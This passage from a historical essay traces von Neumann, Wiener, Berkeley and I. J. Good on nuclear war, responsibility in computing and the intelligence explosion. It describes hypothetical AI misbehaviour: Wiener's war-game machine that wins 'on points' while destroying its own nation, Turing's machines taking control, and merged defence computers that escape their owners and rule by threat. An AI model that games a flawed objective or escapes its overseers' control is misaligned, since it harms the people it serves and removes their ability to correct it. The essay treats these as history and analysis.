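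The remark comes from Blair's obituary, which does not name anyone who heard it, and von Neumann was dead when *Life* printed it. The reviewer in American Heritage's *Prisoners Dilemma* says that *Life* quoted him in 1950, but the reviewer probably confused the date of the remark with the date of the magazine. The obituary also says that von Neumann solved in his head a problem too hard for any existing computer, and Astral Codex Ten's reviewer notes that Blair gives no source for that either. Two other quotations in the obituary also contrast "whether" with "when". Perhaps von Neumann liked to talk that way, or perhaps his friends had polished the stories. An essay republished by Bunk says it is hard to know whether he meant the remark.

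There is better evidence that von Neumann held this opinion than that he used these exact words. Blair also states directly that von Neumann urged the United States to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. Klára wrote that his "blunt statements" about nuclear weapons shocked some of his closest friends and turned them against him.

According to Blair, von Neumann reasoned that the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable and should come soon. He also believed it could never come while Soviet communism controlled half the globe.

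Astral Codex Ten's reviewer offers a different explanation, based on game theory, the mathematics of strategy that von Neumann helped to found. His minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, each player should assume that the opponent will do as much harm as possible, and choose the move that then has the least bad outcome. By this reasoning, if neither side could strike back after a surprise attack, the Soviets would attack as soon as they had enough bombs, so the Americans should attack before the Soviets had any.

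This explanation has two weaknesses. Nuclear war is not a game of that kind, because both sides can lose. The dates do not fit either, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb by 1950 and it was too late to strike before it had any. Time's 1950 article *Background For War* estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 60 bombs. Bombing their factories would not destroy hidden bombs, and the Red Army could occupy Western Europe in reply. The argument is at least coherent for 1946, but much less so for 1950.

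Von Neumann was far from alone in supporting preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote soon after Hiroshima that America should make war on Russia within two years. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners and influenced their work, although they were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. A Pentagon study, *Historical Trends on Preemption*, says this moral aversion was probably the main reason preventive war "never got a serious hearing". Both accounts can be true if officers discussed the idea but presidents did not take it up.

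### Was he inconsistent?

Von Neumann warned that technology might destroy civilisation, but he also did as much as almost anyone to make the most destructive technology work. In 1980 the historian Steve Heims published a joint biography about the contrast between von Neumann and Wiener, who refused military work after the war. Physics Today calls Heims's book an "unfriendly critical study" of von Neumann, and lists Norman Macrae's 1992 biography as the admiring one.

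Von Neumann's work on weapons is usually defended on the grounds that he thought restraint would leave them to others. This follows directly from the *Fortune* essay, because if nobody can enforce a ban, a country that holds back makes itself weaker without making the world safer. His daughter Marina, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, explained his choices similarly. She said he had seen fascism destroy the European universities he loved, and by the 1940s he believed that Soviet communism was the next threat to civilisation. She was convinced that he worked for the military because he thought political freedom was fragile and depended on the United States. The war did affect his views on this, though Marina traced his fear of totalitarianism to the early 1930s.

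This is a good answer to the charge that he contradicted himself but a less complete one to the charge that he was wrong. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to build one, so American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them. An agreement not to test might have stopped them, but the Americans never proposed one. The belief that restraint is hopeless can also be self-fulfilling, because when influential advisers are sure that the other side will not hold back, nobody finds out whether it would have.

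The change in his remedy is harder to explain. In the 1940s, by Blair's account, he concluded that because the globe was so small, the United States should fight a war to clear the way for world government. In 1955 he began from the same premise but recommended patience. The Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, so he may have decided that a preventive war would now do too much harm. He did not say so in the essay. He dismissed every "novel cure-all" there and did not mention that he had once favoured a drastic one.

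## What did Hiroshima change for Norbert Wiener and Edmund Berkeley?

After Hiroshima, Norbert Wiener decided to have nothing more to do with weapons, while his friend von Neumann, who thought restraint was hopeless, went on building them. Wiener refused to send his wartime research to a missile designer, turned down military money, and spent much of his remaining life warning the public about automatic machines. Edmund Berkeley, an actuary who had served in the Navy, tried to persuade the computing profession to think about what its machines were for.

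The bomb clearly changed what Wiener was willing to do. It probably had less effect on his fears about machines, because he said he already had some of them by 1944, and he based his best-known warning partly on a program that played checkers. Berkeley made preventing nuclear war one of the main aims of his life, but accounts differ on how he came to it.

### The autumn of 1945

Wiener did not object to war work while the war lasted. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalled that Bush sent him to see Harold Urey, a chemist who wanted help separating uranium isotopes. Wiener showed little enthusiasm because he did not think he was especially qualified and was busy with his anti-aircraft predictor. He heard no more about it.

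Wiener later learned from younger colleagues that a large project was under way, and he feared that its main product would be radioactive poisons. The news of Hiroshima left him "startled, but not surprised". He had been hoping that something in the bomb would fail at the last minute.

The best evidence of Wiener's state of mind is a letter he wrote on 16 October 1945 to Giorgio de Santillana, a historian of science at MIT. He told de Santillana that he had been recovering from "an acute attack of conscience" ever since the bomb fell. He thought a third world war was likely and did not intend to serve in it. He had seriously considered giving up research, because he knew no way to publish it without letting his inventions reach the wrong hands.

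In his memoir, Wiener explained that he was worried by how few people an atomic raid required, although he accepted that it killed about as many as a heavy raid with ordinary bombs. Earlier wars had needed the sustained effort of millions, but now a few thousand people could threaten millions of others with destruction, at little immediate risk to themselves.

He also doubted that the United States could keep the secret. He pointed out that armies have ciphers meant to last an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but never for ever. By using the bomb, the Americans had also shown every rival that the research would succeed. He suspected that the administrators who had spent billions of dollars on the bomb needed to justify the expense, and he wondered whether they would have used it against a white enemy.

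Wiener claimed that all this passed through his mind on the day of Hiroshima. The letter to de Santillana confirms that he was distressed within weeks, but he must have worked out parts of the argument later, since he illustrates his point about espionage with Klaus Fuchs and the Rosenbergs, whose spying became public only in 1950.

### The letter to a missile engineer

Wiener made his position public through a letter refusing a stranger's request. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies the stranger as an engineer at Boeing. He was working on guided missiles and wanted an out-of-print paper that Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener showed his refusal to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic Monthly*, which printed it in January 1947.

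Wiener misremembered this episode in the memoir. He wrote that the request was for his "newer work" and told the story among the events of autumn 1944. But the letter refers to a wartime paper, and it cannot date from 1944 because it mentions Hiroshima.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that scholars could no longer automatically follow their custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked for it, because Hiroshima had shown that providing information "is not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and he expected the same to happen with missiles. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. To avoid taking part in that, he had to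 take responsibility for whom he told. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Although he was withholding a paper himself, Wiener also attacked official secrecy. During the war, the armed forces had restricted discussion even between scientists on the same project. Wiener thought that continuing this in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He objected to others making the decision for him: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

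Wiener's claim about missiles was too strong, because a guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, and Boeing was then developing a ground-to-air missile to do so. The engineer may well have wanted the paper for much the same job that Wiener had attempted in 1941. Wiener also did not consider deterrence, the idea that a country might own such weapons to discourage others from using theirs. His argument about responsibility does not depend on either point, but he made the decision look easier than it was.

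### The Harvard symposium

Wiener had meanwhile promised to speak at a symposium on large computers that Howard Aiken, the designer of the Mark I, was organising at Harvard with the Navy. Shortly before the symposium, a former colleague proposed him as leader or adviser of a computing project that the National Bureau of Standards was to run in California. Wiener expected the armed forces to take up all the project's capacity for years. He would also have had to accept secrecy and a police examination of his opinions.

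Wiener felt that his *Atlantic* letter obliged him to decline, though he admitted that he would probably have declined anyway because he did not see himself as an administrator. He thought he could not refuse one military connection and keep another, so about two weeks before the symposium he asked Aiken to release him.

By Wiener's account, Aiken agreed, but then just crossed out his name on the printed programmes, which also went to the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this was connected to his letter, and he said it was. Aiken concluded that Wiener had plotted to discredit him. The meeting went ahead from 7 to 10 January 1947. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) reports that 336 people came from universities, industry and government. They saw a demonstration of the Mark I and a preview of its successor, the Mark II.

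### What could one refusal achieve?

Wiener conceded in the letter that the engineer could get the paper without his help. The paper belonged to the government, and he could "only protest pro forma". In 1949 he published his classified monograph on prediction as an ordinary book, so any missile designer could then look up the method. His protest cannot have delayed missiles by much. Its main value was publicity, and he wrote that he was glad of the opportunity to raise the moral issue.

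Another objection is that if scrupulous scientists leave a field, unscrupulous ones will take it over. Wiener accepted this too, at least for his general theory. In a passage from *Cybernetics* reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that such ideas "belong to the age" and that suppressing them would only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended instead that scientists inform the public and work in fields remote from war, such as physiology. Some people hoped that the new science would improve our understanding of society enough to outweigh the power it gave to the unscrupulous, but in 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

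Triclot calls Wiener's position difficult, "if not contradictory". If inventions now come from the work of many people, it is unclear what any one inventor is responsible for. Wiener could answer that he published general science and refused to help with weapons. But his prediction theory was general science that also had military uses. He knew this when he lectured on it at Princeton, not long before the Harvard meeting. He counted on the abstractness of the talk and the "natural inertia" of his colleagues to keep anyone from applying it quickly.

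He could not control where his colleagues worked either. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Wiener recommended his former partner Julian Bigelow to von Neumann in 1946, which helped staff the computer that later ran hydrogen bomb calculations.

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) reports that Wiener refused all Defense Department grants. His decision left him with little part in cybernetics, the field he had founded, when two military-funded laboratories, one of them at MIT, became its main American centers in the 1950s. People can still reasonably refuse to do something that others will do anyway, but a refusal like Wiener's could have slowed weapons research only if many others had joined him, which is roughly what Berkeley later tried to bring about.

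### "Long before Nagasaki"

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen in the new machines a "social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". If so, the bomb did not first make him think of his own field as dangerous.

The memoir gives a similar account and dates it to the autumn of 1944. Wiener recalled reasoning that a fast computer, working through a program on tape or punched cards, could run a factory. It would replace people whose jobs were simple, repeated decisions, and without planning this might cause the worst unemployment yet seen. But he misdated the Boeing letter by two years in the same passage, so his date is not very reliable.

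The wartime evidence supports part of the claim. Wiener described an electronic computer to Bush in 1940, and in the winter of 1944 he was planning a meeting at Princeton of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists interested in such machines. According to Triclot, Wiener saw computers as general processors of information, not just calculators, before the war ended. He therefore already had the technical idea behind the automatic factory. We have to rely on his word that he had also thought about unemployment, but the idea of such a factory leads easily to that concern, and he made the claim within three years of the war.

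Unemployment is also a very different danger from nuclear war, and Hiroshima did not make it more likely. But Wiener could learn from Hiroshima how a government behaves once scientists have given it a powerful invention. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that the bombs "confirmed a belief that had been growing in his mind for many years". This seems about right, since Wiener was already uneasy about machines, and after the bomb he felt obliged to act in public.

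Wiener first took his ideas to the trade unions. Two union officials were friendly but would not pass them on to their members. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, who took him much more seriously. They considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but nothing came of it. In his popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

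By 1956 Wiener was calmer about automation. Large numbers of managers now came to hear him, and fewer young Americans wanted unskilled factory jobs. He thought the automatic factory might be arriving at about the right time. It arrived much more slowly than he expected, partly because engineers struggled to give machines useful vision.

Wiener also feared that machines might not do what people wanted. In a passage of *The Machine Age* (1949) quoted by Vice, he warned that when a machine can learn, every degree of independence we give it is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The *New York Times* had requested the article but never printed it, and a scholar found it in the MIT archives in 2012.

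This fear fluctuated in the years after Hiroshima. In a paper of the early 1950s, quoted by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel (1981), Wiener wrote that computers were at a much lower level of organisation than the brain, and that the danger they posed was only that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". By the end of the decade he was alarmed again, and his recurring example was a machine that had learned to play a game.

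### The machine that wins on points

The game was checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move on such things as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Because the weights are fixed, an opponent can eventually find a trick that works every time. A learning program changes the weights to fit the games it has won. Samuel, who wrote the best-known program of this kind, reported that it could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of things that might matter, without saying how much each mattered.

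Wiener (1960) used this to attack the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began as a lecture in December 1959. The belief was comforting because it suggested that people could always step in and change what the machine was doing. Wiener agreed that, in principle, people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he argued that the machine might finish its task long before then.

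An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles may work perfectly, but he falls because he gets no signal from them about his position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory might program it for maximum output and go bankrupt, with a stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he discovers that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

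The factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people who use a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere should first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. *TASRA (2023)*, a survey of the risks of AI, cites this passage as an early warning.

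Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be destroyed before there were enough examples. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the nation.

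Suppose the game awards three points for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts one for each of the player's own cities lost. A war that destroys 20 bases and costs 30 cities scores 30 points, while peace scores nothing. A machine that learns to get the highest score will choose the war, and improving its learning will only make it better at finding such plans.

The example appears in the 1960 paper, and Wiener returned to it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), warning that the machine would pursue victory even if this exterminated its own side, unless the programmers had defined victory to include survival. In another passage from the book, quoted by Brain Pickings, he described how hard it is to leave decisions to an "inexorable machine" when people have to ask it the right questions in advance.

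Wiener's argument is strong because it assumes so little. A disaster requires only that people give a machine the wrong purpose and cannot correct it in time. The machine does not have to be conscious, hostile or even very intelligent. Von Neumann had already pointed out in the 1950s that missile defence would have to react almost instantly, so it was realistic to think that people might not be able to correct a machine in time. Wiener told people to make sure the purpose was right, but offered no way of checking it.

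He also weakened his case by mixing it with a different argument, that intelligent machines are like slaves, who cannot be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. A clever Greek slave, he wrote, must often have controlled his Roman master. But the machine in the war game causes a disaster by following its instructions too literally, whereas a slave disobeys because he has interests of his own. Wiener gave no good reason to think that a machine would acquire such interests.

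### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* gives an extract, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them under the programmer's rules. He thought that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

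This is a good answer to Wiener's comparison with slaves. It also rightly keeps a company responsible for harm its machine does, rather than letting the company blame the machine.

Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's war game, where the machine has no will and carries out the programmer's stated intention exactly. The harm comes from the "subsidiary intentions", which Samuel admits the machine works out for itself. His own checkers program worked in this way: he gave it the aim of winning, and it found ways to win that he could not have found himself. In checkers this is harmless, because winning is all the programmer wants.

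Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their language suggests. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, but that it was "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people. Samuel might have agreed. They disagreed mainly about whether programmers could be trusted to state what they wanted and notice their mistakes in time, and Samuel's point about the will has no bearing on that question.

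Samuel did not change his mind. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work in 1981, he described Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown them to be largely unjustified. But he also conceded that computers had gone well beyond the limits Wiener once set for them. In one draft he added that Wiener's obsession would have been "greatly increased" if Wiener had foreseen this.

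### Why did Berkeley leave Prudential?

Berkeley had worked for Aiken at Harvard during the war, helping to develop the Mark II. In 1946 he returned to the Prudential insurance company, where he studied how the firm could use computers. At the symposium from which Wiener withdrew, Samuel Caldwell of MIT called for an association of people interested in computing machinery. Later in 1947 Berkeley invited seven friends to a meeting that founded one, and he became its first secretary. It was soon renamed the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and is now one of the main professional societies in computing.

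Edmund Berkeley left Prudential in 1948. According to SNAC, an online collection of archival biographies, working on a project to identify the greatest hazards of modern life had convinced him that nuclear war was the worst of them. Prudential dropped the project and forbade him to continue it in his own time, fearing it would reflect badly on the company. He felt it was his duty to work against nuclear war, so he resigned.

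Berkeley gave a different account in 1955, writing for the twenty-fifth anniversary of his Harvard class, which Longo (2013) quotes in *On the Procrustean Bed*. He said he had spent about two-thirds of his time on computers, the most satisfying work he had yet had, until a change of vice-presidents cut most of it. He did not mention nuclear war, and he wrote that he was convinced the Russians would never start a shooting war with the United States.

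Both accounts could be true. The remaining third of his time could have gone to the hazards project, and he may have had both reasons for leaving. In the same 1955 text, he said that he no longer spoke as freely because of Senator Joseph McCarthy. Worry about seeming disloyal would have given him good reason to leave out a quarrel over nuclear war, so his silence is weak evidence against the story.

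If the SNAC account is correct, the bomb led more directly to Berkeley's concern about nuclear war than to Wiener's concern about machines. Berkeley seems to have reached his concern by comparing dangers, as an actuary might, rather than through sudden shock at the news of Hiroshima.

### Teaching people to think

In 1949 Berkeley published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, one of the first books about computers for the general public. He was optimistic about what the machines could do. But he devoted the final chapter to how society might control them, and discussed *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and kill nearly everyone. Berkeley was writing about control at almost the same time as Wiener, and for a much wider readership than that of the mathematical parts of *Cybernetics*.

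Berkeley then tried to spread clear thinking directly. He sold small robots and computers, including a mail-order kit for about $20. Longo writes that he expected people who built them to learn logic and scientific reasoning and apply these to social questions for the benefit of humanity. This plan has the same weakness as Engelbart's hope for better tools, since people who reason better may also design better weapons. Berkeley saw this happening in his own profession, as more and more computer scientists went into military work. He stayed out of it himself and wrote in 1952 that he did not wish to be "contaminated with classified information".

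### The locksmith

Berkeley started a magazine, *Computers and Automation*, in 1951. In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, he asked in the magazine whether computers and the missiles they guided were "a curse or a blessing", and what responsibility scientists had for what they produced. Many readers replied, and about half of them did not think the question was their concern.

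Berkeley answered with a parable. A stranger asks a locksmith to open a safe, but will not say whose it is and insists on blindfolding him. The locksmith is uneasy, but he needs the money and tells himself that the stranger would only find someone else. After several years he opens the safe. He then reads in the newspaper that it contained a guidance system for flying weapons, some as small as a wasp, and that the stranger can now use them to kill anyone in the world and intends to rule it.

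Berkeley argued that a locksmith must by law make sure a customer has a right to open a safe, and must check more carefully when the contents are more valuable. He said computer scientists who designed missile guidance had the same duty. In support, he cited the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which had rejected obedience to orders as a complete defence.

The parable is a good reply to the excuse that someone else would do the work. We would not accept that excuse from a real locksmith, even if it were true. But the parable assumes what Berkeley needed to prove by making the stranger a criminal. An engineer who designed American missiles knew who his customer was, and might have believed that the missiles would prevent a war. The Nuremberg judges condemned planning and starting aggressive wars, which is not the same as owning weapons.

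Berkeley made a stronger argument when he pointed out that long-range missiles depended on three groups: those who made the warheads, the rocket motors and the guidance systems. The missiles would not work without computer scientists. Wiener was replaced when he refused, as any one person could be, but it would be hard to replace a whole profession that refused together.

### The ACM committee

In June 1958 Berkeley asked the ACM to set up a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. Its four members soon disagreed. The chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, at first thought the association had "a purely scientific function" and should explore what computers could do, regardless of whether others used them for good or ill. He also pointed out that many members did government work. Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician at Wayne State University, thought loyalty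 to one's own country had to come before loyalty to the United Nations. Berkeley wanted the committee to consider the interests of computer people in every country.

Despite these differences, their report of November 1958 stated firmly that a computer scientist could not rightly ignore his responsibilities, hand them over to someone else, neglect to think about the effects of his work, or avoid choosing when his duties conflicted. It listed traffic control, translation, and research on cancer and mental illness as examples of good uses.

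As an example of a bad use, it quoted William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He predicted that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would decide to destroy an enemy nation, and that anyone who shouted for time to check the calculations would already be too late. Wiener described the same problem of late intervention in his lecture thirteen months later, and added that the machine might also be pursuing the wrong aim.

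The committee asked the ACM only to publish the report and encourage discussion, not to take a position. The ACM's council postponed a decision in December, accepted the report in March 1959, and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis". Berkeley had persuaded his colleagues that they should think about the question, but they had not agreed on what to do. The people whose refusal would have mattered most earned their salaries from military work and had the most to lose by refusing.

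Berkeley continued his campaign outside the ACM and joined the national board of SANE, an organisation that opposed the nuclear arms race. In August 1972 the ACM invited him to speak at its twenty-fifth anniversary dinner in Boston as its founder. In a speech of less than seven minutes, he told anyone working on military uses of computers to quit, accused the ACM of "gross neglect of responsibility", and criticised Honeywell by name for designing antipersonnel bombs for the Vietnam War. Several prominent members walked out, led by Grace Hopper, a leading programmer who had worked beside him in Aiken's laboratory.

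In the same speech he predicted that humanity would be extinct in 500 years. He blamed nuclear weapons and irreversible changes to the environment, such as rising carbon dioxide, and called for an association for the "Prevention of Doomsday". Berkeley was explicitly describing what Bostrom later called existential risk, though he offered no calculation and said the situation was "too hard to analyze".

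According to IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley*, the ACM never publicly referred to the speech. Berkeley was still giving the same warning in early 1988, shortly before he died, in the last issue of his magazine that he contributed to. He wrote that if nuclear war came, there would be "zero computer field and zero people".

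## Why did I. J. Good think survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine?

Unlike Berkeley, who wanted computer scientists to refuse dangerous work, I. J. Good wanted them to build a machine cleverer than any human, and soon. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He said very little about why. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and nerve cells, and the few pages on the machine's value do not mention nuclear weapons.

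Good never properly argued for his claim that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, but his earlier writings partly explain it. He was writing about runaway machine intelligence well before the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1958 he thought it might exterminate humanity. In 1962 he suggested that it might also end the rivalry between America and Russia.

### Turing's heresy

Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players at Bletchley Park, according to Barrat. Turing later gave a talk on the subject, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951), on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Max Newman, who had run the Colossus section during the war, was a regular on the panel that discussed such talks with Turing and other guests.

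Turing asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought these people would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He thought it would not take the machines long to "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the people of an imaginary country have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and replace them.

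In another broadcast that year, Turing said that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

Turing was partly teasing his audience, but his reasoning does not depend on the jokes. He did not connect it with the war or the atomic bomb, or suggest that the machines would save anyone. He also left out the step that Good made famous, in which machines design their own successors. Good later cited his own 1951 book review as an early source for that idea. The two men were friends and had discussed the subject for years, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

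### Utopia or extermination

On 17 December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State. IBM had hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Rosenblatt wanted it to learn to recognise shapes without a programmer specifying what to look for. In the Perceptron, a grid of sensory points, each on or off, sends signals along random connections to a layer of artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up its signals, multiplies the total by a number called its value, and passes the result to the units that give the machine's answer. The experimenter trains the machine by raising the values of neurons that lead to correct answers.

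Good was lukewarm about Rosenblatt's results. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and there was only a "rumour" that the machine could tell squares from circles. Good's short list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with the choice of a good name and the publicity it had attracted, including a grant of $100,000. But he approved of the general approach. People can recognise a face without being able to draw it, so nobody could write out the rules for a computer to follow. A machine that copied some of the brain's structure might not need those rules.

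In the printed lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1988. Once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. This might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

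Good thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near "the critical size", so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore valued attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

"Explosion" and "critical size" are familiar terms from nuclear physics. A chain reaction dies out in a piece of uranium below the critical size but can grow in a slightly larger piece. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing had already compared minds to atomic piles and wondered whether a machine could also go critical. The bomb evidently gave both men a picture of sudden growth, but that picture falls far short of a motive, and nothing in Good's lecture suggests that humanity needed the machine to survive.

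### An oracle for the United Nations

Good's clearest response to the Cold War is *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology of half-formed ideas that he helped to edit. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since evolution had taken billions of years to produce the lizard and only about a million to produce human beings. With far more money, he thought, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and with a little more, the level of a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

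Good thought such machines would solve scientific problems very quickly and could also give political and economic advice. People would need that advice because the machines would bring overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. If the advice was sensible and came out of suitably impressive boxes, people would at last have "an effective deus ex machina", like the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve a plot.

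Good worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted the world to end up with a single oracle controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines might meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this "a possible route to world government".

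Good was clearly enjoying himself, but his suggestion addresses a serious problem. Von Neumann had argued in 1955 that governments willing to obey a world authority would already have settled the conflicts that made one necessary. Good's machines would avoid this problem by reaching the agreement themselves. This suggestion is the closest he came to explaining how a superior intelligence might prevent a third world war, although he did not mention nuclear weapons here either.

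The plan depends heavily on the word "presumably". An American machine might well calculate that war would ruin both countries and that a merger would be better. But if it needed Washington's permission to merge, the two governments would still have to agree, which was the original difficulty. If it merged without permission, its owners would have lost control of it, and it is not obvious why the United Nations would control it any better. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the American and Soviet defence computers merge in a similar way and rule the world by threatening to fire their missiles.

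Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, 20 years after his IBM lecture. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes another speculation of 1962 that shows how he was thinking. He expected that by 1978 electronic components would pulse ten billion times a second, and that a million of them might be enough to model the cerebral cortex. Together they would produce 10¹⁶ pulses a second. By his count the cortex has roughly ten billion neurons, which produce at most 10¹³ pulses a second if none fires more than a thousand times a second. He had therefore allowed a thousandfold margin, but components that fast did not arrive. The Cray-1, among the fastest computers of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second, less than a hundredth of the rate he had predicted.

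Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, his main hope for an explosion in science was to breed human geniuses, who might then work out how to get machines past that limit.

### The explosion argument

Good presented the ideas behind the 1965 paper at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers the following January. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. The best-known passage takes up only a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

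1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors can do the same, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. People then need never invent anything again, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

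The third step is sound. If the first machine is the best that human engineers could make, a better engineer ought to be able to improve on it. Good did not fully support the fourth step, because the improvements might get smaller each time. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, then after 25 generations the machines are nearly eleven times as capable as the first. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, capability levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

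Good did not discuss which pattern was more likely. One of the editors of *The Scientist Speculates* had added a note to Good's chapter warning that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a long time to solve some scientific problems. The editor's example, psychical research, is odd, but the point is reasonable, because a clever machine may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to make a part.

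This objection affects only how far and how fast the machines would pull ahead, since an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people by definition, before it has designed anything. The more important question is whether anyone can build such a machine at all, and here Good argued mainly from cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good replied that if engineers could build a machine with human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He called this only "fairly probable" and gave no evidence for the factor of two.

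Good thought the machine would probably contain a vast network of artificial neurons working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would have a strong connection, and training would adjust the tuning. He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

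### The survival claim

Even if the explosion argument is right, it covers only what would happen after someone built the machine. To conclude that humanity would die out without the machine, Good also needed to show that something else was likely to destroy humanity, that the machine could prevent this, and that people could not prevent it by other means.

Good offered a little support for the last of these and none for the other two. He wrote that the machine would "give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely", which nearly repeats his opening sentence. He also wrote that machines might solve the problems they created as well as those "created by microbes and men". Disease and war would fit that description, but he did not name a particular danger or say how likely it was.

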